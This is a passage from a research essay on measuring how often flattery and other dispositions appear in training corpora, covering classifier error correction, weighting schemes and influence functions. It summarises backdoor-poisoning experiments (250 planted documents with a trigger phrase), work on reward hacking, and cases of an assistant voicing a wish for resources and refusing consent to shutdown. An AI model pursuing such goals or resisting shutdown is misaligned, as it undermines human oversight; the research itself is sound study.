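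2. Cut each document into passages wherever the speaker or the frame changes.
3. Label each passage for its kind (describes, enacts, both or neither, and whether an enactment is embedded), its bearer, its person and its polarity.
4. Have at least two people label the same passages independently, measure how often they agree, and revise the instructions where they don't.
5. Train or prompt a classifier using some of the labelled passages, and measure its errors on the rest.
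6. Run the classifier on the whole corpus and correct its count for those errors.

Some invented lines from the news story about the flattering chatbot illustrate the labels for step 3. "Person" here records whether the speaker is the bearer.

| Passage | Kind | Bearer | Person | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The chatbot praises every plan that users show it." | Describes | Chatbot | Third | Has the disposition |
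| "Selling ice by post is visionary!" (the chatbot, quoted) | Enacts, embedded | Chatbot | First | None |
| "I never flatter anyone." (the chatbot, quoted) | Describes | Chatbot | First | Lacks the disposition |
| "The company has 200 employees." | Neither | None | None | None |

The random sample has to stay separate from the likely examples because a classifier's measured accuracy depends heavily on the texts used to test it. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tested an automatic scorer that judged whether chatbots made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. The scorer's F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.92 on a balanced sample but 0.67 on a sample with extra difficult cases.

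Simple percentages are a poor measure of agreement for a rare disposition. If two annotators each marked 2 passages in 1,000 as flattery at random, they would still agree on about 99.6% of passages. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and close to 0 when they label at random. The experts who labelled pages for Mendu and colleagues, each with more than five years of experience with harmful content, reached 0.77. Flattery would probably be harder to label consistently, because annotators often have to guess whether praise is sincere.

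A classifier's training data can also contain accidental clues. If every enacting example is a letter and every describing one is an article, the classifier can score well by learning to recognise letters. Yadav and Bhardwaj found an extreme case in an existing set of 500 comments, where a rule that only checked for a censored word classified every comment correctly. The researcher should include articles that flatter and letters that discuss flattery, and test the classifier on types of document it did not train on. Paired examples also help, such as a courtier's letter on its own and the same letter quoted in a history article. The classifier should find flattery in both but mark only the quoted letter as embedded.

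Small error rates for passages can become large ones for documents. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of passages, and one flagged passage is enough for a document to count as enacting, about 2% of 20-passage documents will be wrongly flagged too. The error rates in step 5 should therefore be for the unit the researcher plans to count. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model labelled segments of 2,977 police incident logs, and the researchers combined the labels for each incident before correcting the totals. The correction lowered the estimate for every type of vulnerability because the model had flagged vulnerability too often, and estimates for the rarer types still had wide confidence intervals.

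### Correcting the count

The correction in step 6 uses two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of enacting documents that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of all other documents that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged documents are a mixture of hits and false alarms, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

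Solving for prevalence gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 documents, each document enacts flattery, describes it or does neither. The classifier is supposed to flag only those that enact it.

| Kind of document | Number | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
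| Enacts flattery | 2,000 | 90% | 1,800 |
| Describes flattery | 6,000 | 60% | 3,600 |
| Neither | 992,000 | 0.1% | 992 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.64% | 6,392 |

This classifier labels 99.5% of the documents correctly, but it flags more than three times the true number of enactments. Only 28% of the documents it flags enact flattery, and more than half are descriptions. It mistakes 60% of descriptions for enactments, a higher error rate than GPT-4 had in any of the tests of use and mention. But even if that rate were 20%, the classifier would flag 3,992 documents, and fewer than half of them would enact flattery.

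The correction works perfectly here. Sensitivity is 0.9. The classifier wrongly flags 4,592 of the 998,000 documents that do not enact flattery, so specificity is 0.9954 (0.995399 before rounding). The formula gives:

(0.006392 + 0.995399 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995399 − 1) = 0.0020

That is 2,000 documents in a million, the true number.

In practice, nobody knows the specificity this precisely. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty that imperfectly known error rates add. If the researcher estimated specificity from 1,000 hand-labelled documents, the 95% confidence interval around 2,000 would be about ±4,700, which is too wide to be useful. With a random sample of 100,000 labelled documents, it would shrink to roughly ±480. But counting the documents in that sample that enact flattery and scaling up would give an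 interval of only about ±280, so using the classifier would make the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues likewise found that, when seven language models judged chatbot answers, human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than any of the models did with the correction.

Specificity matters so much because the target text is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the same correction to a model that judged whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. The model's specificity was 0.968, based on 94 pairs. That may be adequate when a large share of the pairs are similar, but in the invented corpus, which has 2,000 real cases, it would produce about 32,000 false alarms. A classifier may also flag nothing at all. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a case and points out that no correction can then recover the true prevalence, because there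 is no signal left to adjust.

For a rare disposition, using the classifier to choose which documents people read is much more efficient. If the researcher labelled a random 1,000 of the 6,392 flagged documents, she would find that about 28% enact flattery, which implies about 1,800 such documents in the flagged set, give or take 160. Dividing by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives 2,000 again. To measure sensitivity, she needs a separate set of enacting documents found without the classifier. Reading a sample of unflagged documents would hardly help, because only about one in 5,000 of them enacts flattery.

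### When the correction fails

Suppose she uses the sensitivity and specificity from the first corpus to correct counts for two others. All three contain 2,000 enacting documents, and the classifier's error rate on each kind of document stays the same. The corpora differ only in the number of descriptions they contain.

| | First corpus | More descriptions | Fewer descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
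| Enacts flattery | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Describes flattery | 6,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 6,392 | 14,778 | 3,397 |
| Corrected estimate | 2,000 | 11,366 | −1,345 |

One estimate is more than five times too high and the other is negative, because specificity is an average over all documents that do not enact flattery. The classifier flags 60% of descriptions but only 0.1% of unrelated documents, so specificity changes with the proportion of descriptions.

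Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when enacting text is more or less common in the new corpus than in the labelled sample, which is an advantage over some alternatives. But the correction assumes that the error rates for enacting and non-enacting documents stay the same, and here the rate for non-enacting documents changes because that group has a different composition. *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift* (2020) explains this source of bias in general terms, and experiments in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) confirmed that the adjustment can then become "detrimental". This happens in the corpus with few descriptions, where the uncorrected count of 3,397 is closer to the truth than the corrected count of −1,345.

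The balance between the two kinds of text probably varies this much in real corpora. The shares that Mendu and colleagues report work out to about 0.8 topical pages for every toxic one in Common Crawl, 2.7 in FineWeb and 3.2 in C4. They did not correct these shares for the prompt's errors, so the true ratios may differ. Still, it would be risky to use error rates measured on one of these corpora to correct a count in another.

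One remedy is to treat descriptions as a separate class. If the researcher knows that the second corpus contains 20,000 descriptions, she can subtract the 12,000 that the classifier flags, along with the 978 unrelated documents it flags. That leaves 1,800 flagged documents, and dividing by 0.9 gives an estimate of 2,000 enacting documents. A classifier with separate labels for describing and enacting text would let her estimate both numbers at once, and Lee and colleagues extend their method to more than two labels. But documents within a class also vary, so error rates can still differ between corpora. A corpus whose articles quote flatterers at length will probably cause more false alarms than one whose articles only summarise them.

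Fresh labels from each corpus are safer, particularly for comparisons. Despite its good overall score, Crayton's scorer had a false-positive rate of 2.6% for one type of prompt and 33.3% for another. With only 48 responses for each type, chance could explain much of that gap. In a larger test on matched cases, one kind of pressure raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to a separate language model used as the reference. When Crayton applied the correction to another comparison, it gave a difference of 3.2 points (95% interval −14.6 to 19.7), whereas labelling the matched cases directly gave 7.0 points (95% interval 2.1 to 11.8).

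## Which texts a frequency count should include

Suppose a researcher has corrected her classifier's errors and knows exactly how many documents of each kind two corpora contain. Each corpus has a million documents, and no document belongs to both kinds.

| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Enacts flattery | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Describes flattery | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 8,000 | 5,000 |

If she counts only enacting documents, B has twice as much flattery as A, but if she counts both kinds, A has 60% more than B. Both counts are accurate, so better measurement can't settle which has more flattery. She has to choose which texts to include, and the choice depends on what she wants to find out.

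### Four rules

One rule is to count only enacting text. It assumes that a model learns to flatter by predicting flattering words, and that descriptions of flattery add too little to matter. The first assumption may be wrong, since a courtier's compliments could teach a model how courtiers write to kings without changing how it answers users as an assistant. Enacting text can even make a behaviour easier to remove later, as it did for models that were trained on 4chan posts and ended up less toxic after correction. The second assumption conflicts with the results of Hu and colleagues, who found that training on documents about reward hacking increased it even though the documents didn't demonstrate it.

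Counting descriptions and enactments together makes sense if both push a model in the same direction and by similar amounts. The main problem with assuming the same direction is that some descriptions deny the disposition. An article stating that the chancellor never flatters anyone would add one to the count for flattery, yet documents denying that Claude hacks made the XL model hack less. The amounts probably differ too, since in the experiment with AI clerks, general discussion of the Charter had only about a third of the effect of documents that included worked examples. A combined count does have the practical advantage of staying correct when a classifier mistakes descriptions for enactments.

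A more cautious researcher could keep separate tallies by kind, bearer, person and polarity. This is worth the effort only if the labels mark differences that affect behaviour, if people can apply them reliably, and if somebody can use the resulting list of numbers. Each condition is open to challenge:

- Some differences may be too small to matter. In the experiment on beliefs about the self, another person's thoughts had at least three quarters of the effect of the model's own replies.
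- The tallies become small. With three kinds of bearer (humans, AI systems in general and the model by name), there are 12 tallies for descriptions and 6 for enactments, free and embedded. A random sample of 100,000 documents from corpus A would include about 200 enactments, give or take 28. A tally with a twentieth of those would have about 10, give or take 6.
- The list may not rank the corpora at all. A has more descriptions and B has more enactments, so neither has more flattery on every tally.

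Separate tallies are inconvenient for anyone who needs a single number, but a researcher can combine them later and could not recover them from a total.

The remaining rule gives each kind of text a weight according to its measured effect on behaviour:

exposure = Σ_k w_k · n_k

Here n_k is the number of documents of kind k, and w_k is the effect of one such document. Counting only enactments amounts to giving descriptions a weight of 0, and the combined count gives both kinds a weight of 1. If an enactment has a weight of 1 and a description has a weight of w, the two corpora are equal when:

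2,000 + 6,000w = 4,000 + 1,000w

This gives w = 0.4. To rank these corpora, the researcher only needs to know whether a description has more or less than 0.4 times the effect of an enactment.

Polarity can still reverse the ranking. With w = 0.5, A scores 5,000 and B scores 4,500. But if 2,000 of A's descriptions deny that someone flatters, and each denial has a weight of −0.5, A's score falls to 3,000, below B's.

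The weighted count assumes that researchers can measure these effects, that a weight measured in one setting holds in another, and that the effects can be added together. Measuring the effects is expensive. The second assumption is hard to defend because the same documents have had different effects at different stages of training. The third fails when texts reinforce each other, as in the experiments by Li, Wichers and colleagues, where documents and demonstrations together had a much larger effect than either had alone.

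### Which rule suits which question

A researcher who wants to know where a model could have learned a manner of writing should count text that enacts it. Text that describes flattery may change how often a model flatters, but most of it contains few phrases for the model to copy. The count should also include enactments embedded in other text, preferably recorded separately, because the frame around them can affect when the model uses what it has learned. By this measure, B has more flattery than A.

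A researcher who wants to know what the training data contains about AI systems should count descriptions of AI systems' dispositions, separated by polarity. She should also count reports of single acts, which made up much of the text in the experiments by Tice and colleagues. The totals for A and B don't help here because they aren't broken down by who is being described, so all 6,000 of A's descriptions could be about courtiers.

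Text that describes flattery and text that enacts it are both relevant to whether a model can recognise it. The most useful documents are probably those that connect the word with an example, such as a review that calls a letter fawning and then quotes it. Variety may matter as well as volume. In the country-comparison experiments in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, the models learned faster when every name was equally common in the training data. So 2,000 letters by one courtier may teach a model less about flattery in general than 2,000 letters by different people.

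Why a particular assistant flatters its users is a separate question about causes, and only the weighted count is an attempt to measure them.

### Measuring the weights

The direct way to estimate a weight is to add a known dose. The researcher trains one model on a corpus and another on the same corpus plus d documents of kind k. She then measures how often each model flatters:

w_k = (rate with the added documents − rate without them) / d

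Suppose the first model flatters in 20% of its replies. Adding 10,000 letters raises the rate to 24%, and adding 10,000 articles about flattery instead raises it to 21%. The weights are then 0.4 percentage points per thousand letters and 0.1 per thousand articles. The ratio of an article's effect to a letter's is 0.25, which is below the threshold of 0.4, so B ranks higher.

The one-point rise would be hard to detect. If the researcher tested each model on 1,000 separate prompts, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about ±3.5 points. A margin of ±1 point would take about 12,500 prompts per model. More prompts don't reduce the variation between training runs, so she would also have to repeat the training. For 18 kinds of text, two doses and three runs of each, plus three runs with nothing added, she would need 111 runs. One run by Tice and colleagues cost about $40,000, so 111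 would cost about $4.4 million. Finetuning would be much cheaper, but it would measure the effect of concentrated text at the end of training.

Even with the money, a researcher might not find a single weight for each kind of text. Hu and colleagues trained for three passes over each of their datasets, and most of the change in the rate of hacking came during the first pass. For the hacking set, a weight calculated from the first 59 million tokens would be several times as large as one calculated from all 450 million. Repetition adds less and less, and identical copies may add nothing, as Berglund and colleagues found with their 300 copies of each chatbot description.

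The weights also depend on timing. Tice and colleagues got a larger shift in base models from a tenth as much text when it came in the final 1% of training. Post-training can reverse a weight's sign. A 4chan post would have a positive weight for toxicity in the base model and a negative one after correction, so anyone who reports a weight has to give the training stage at which it was measured.

Documents of the same kind also differ in their effects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful training examples cause more broad misbehaviour than others, and that which ones cause the most depends on the model. A weight for "letters that flatter" is therefore an average over a particular set of letters in a particular model. It could help predict the effect of adding a few more letters like them, but applying it to a corpus with very different letters would be risky.

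### Why a corpus share may not predict an effect

The same number of documents may matter just as much in a larger corpus, though researchers often report prevalence as a share of the corpus, which suggests otherwise. The best evidence for this comes from backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each document they planted contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

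The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a roughly 22-fold drop that did not reduce the effect.

In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of planted documents more widely, from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many such documents the model had trained on so far. Similarly, increasing the number of harmless examples in finetuning from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

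These results favour counts over shares, but they don't support giving every document a fixed weight, because the effect seems to have a threshold. Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, and treated a rise above 50 as success. With 250 documents, the rise was over 200. If every document had contributed equally, 100 documents would have produced a rise of more than 80, but the attack failed with 100.

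How the documents are spread through the training data can also matter. A model processes its training data in batches and updates its parameters after each one. When planted documents made up a large part of a batch, the German backdoor required more of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor. They expect this to matter little in realistic attacks, where few planted documents would share a batch. It should also matter little for most natural text, which would be similarly spread out. The backdoor faded slowly during further training on clean data, at a rate that depended on how the planted documents had been mixed in.

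Corpus size may have made so little difference because only gibberish follows the trigger, whereas both candid and flattering replies follow bad poems. If so, a count of flattery should come with a count of the times someone could have flattered but did not. For example, two corpora of the same size might each contain 4,000 flattering replies to requests for an opinion, but one also has 1,000 candid replies and the other has 36,000. Flattery is equally common in both corpora overall, but it makes up 80% of these replies in the first and 10% in the second. This share seems a better guide than overall frequency to how a model will respond to a poem, though none of the backdoor experiments tested this.

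### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions are an attempt to estimate the effect of a single document without training another model. The method comes from statistics, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It estimates how much the log-probability of a given answer would change if the training data contained one more copy of a document. Apart from a constant that depends on the size of the corpus:

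influence = g_answerᵀ · H⁻¹ · g_document

Here g_document is the direction in which training on the document moves the parameters, and g_answer is the direction that makes the answer more likely. H describes how sharply the loss on the whole corpus curves in each direction. Dividing by H gives less weight to changes that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

Take a model with only two parameters, in which g_answer is (1, 2), and H has a curvature of 2 for the first parameter and 4 for the second. A letter with g_document = (3, 1) has an influence of:

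(1 × 3) / 2 + (2 × 1) / 4 = 2

An article with g_document = (3, −6) has an influence of 1.5 − 3 = −1.5, so it makes the answer less likely. In a real model, H has a row and a column for every parameter and is far too large to compute, so Grosse and colleagues used an approximation.

After scaling, an influence of 1 means one extra copy of a document would multiply the probability of the answer by about 2.7. In the scores Grosse and colleagues plotted for eight answers, no document reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. The influence was spread across a great many documents, but very unevenly. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the answer. This unevenness is another reason to distrust an average weight.

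When asked about its goals, an early assistant playing a dangerous AI said it wanted to become superintelligent and acquire resources. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the training sequences that most influenced this answer were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. These articles mostly describe AI systems, which is evidence that a frequency count meant to explain behaviour should include descriptions.

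The most influential sequences changed greatly with model size. For an answer about making paperclips, one highly influential sequence in the 810-million-parameter model was the word "paper" repeated. In the largest model, the most influential sequences were articles about AI risk. Weights estimated in a small model may therefore reflect matching words more than matching content.

Grosse and colleagues analysed base models, although the answers came from a larger model with further training. They also searched only a fraction of the pretraining data. More fundamentally, the formula estimates the effect of a small change to a finished model, which can differ from the effect of retraining on different data.

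Later tests of influence functions have had mixed results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that the method performed poorly in most settings, partly because a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing training examples or giving them more weight.

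Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions by retraining small models. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical construction, or with both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". They trained one model with these sentences and one without, and selected test items that only the first model got right. Then they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

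| Target | Largest share of the top ten that contained the target |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 86% |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a model trained on mixed public text | 35% |
| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

For sentences like "The boy hurt himself", a simple keyword method got all ten right, but many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model with "himself" even though it lacks the word. For facts in the Wikipedia model, about two thirds of the top sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. If the same happens with flattery, the top documents for a flattering reply to a poet might include sincere reviews and articles on poetry.

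A researcher could weight each kind of document by its average influence, which would take much less compute than 111 training runs, but she would have to watch for a bias towards short texts. Sindlinger and colleagues rescaled the influence scores so that documents with unusually large effects on the parameters would not dominate. They think this gave too much importance to single words in very short sentences, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Letters tend to be shorter than articles, so rescaled scores might be too high for enacting text simply because of its length.

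*Concept Influence* (2026) addresses a different weakness. It targets the model's internal representation of a trait, such as sycophancy, instead of the wording of one answer. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, this finds the documents behind a trait more directly, while the standard method tends to return documents about the general subject of the prompt. This suits a disposition better, because a disposition by definition appears in answers on many subjects. Retraining without the highly ranked documents would still be the best check.

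### Do descriptions of flattering people belong in the count?

Most text about flattery is about humans. There is so much of it that the choice of whether to include it when explaining a flattering assistant may matter more than any other. In a hypothetical corpus with 5,000 descriptions of AI assistants who flatter and 1,000,000 of people who do, the two groups would contribute equally if a description of a person had only 1/200 of the effect of a description of an assistant. No experiment so far could distinguish a relative effect that small from zero.

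One piece of evidence for including texts about humans comes from Grosse and colleagues, who studied an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. The most influential sequences for the largest model were mainly science fiction about lifelike AI systems, but the second most influential was about a man who has collapsed in the desert and is too weak to crawl away from a snake. Grosse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model generalised from a human's will to survive. Because the story is about one man and doesn't claim that people in general cling to life, it supports including stories about human characters more than descriptions of human habits.

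Vetter and colleagues amplified internal features to make models behave harmfully. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest of these features, which they labelled "Propagandistic Praise", raised the share of misaligned answers to 24.6%. Across several models, the web documents that activated such features most strongly included many opinion posts and fan pages about fictional characters. Finetuning on the top 1,000 documents for a feature strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases. Text about people and characters can therefore affect features that also influence how a model behaves as an assistant.

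The effect on behaviour was much weaker. When Vetter and colleagues turned human-written documents into replies to a user without changing their content, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, and that model was incoherent about a third of the time. Machine-written exchanges on the same subjects raised the rate to 10.4% in Gemma 3 27B, compared with 4.0% for exchanges based on random documents. The subject mattered mainly when the text looked like an assistant's answer. Vetter and colleagues suggest that finetuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant. If so, descriptions of people who flatter could help form the persona without making the assistant adopt it.

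The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that text about humans can't simply replace text about AI. Their filter lowered the share of misaligned choices even though it should have left most stories of human deceit and ambition in place. The remaining misaligned choices might come partly from text about humans, but they might also be guesses by small models.

For now, the researcher should count descriptions of humans separately and report her explanation with and without them. If the ranking of two corpora changes when she gives these descriptions a small weight, she doesn't know which corpus is more likely to produce a flattering assistant. A direct test would add equal amounts of the same descriptions to two training runs, attributing the disposition to courtiers in one and to AI assistants in the other. The experiment with Sam's thoughts compared speakers in this way, but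 it used text that enacts the disposition. Brazilek and Tidmarsh changed more than who had the disposition in their documents on animal welfare.
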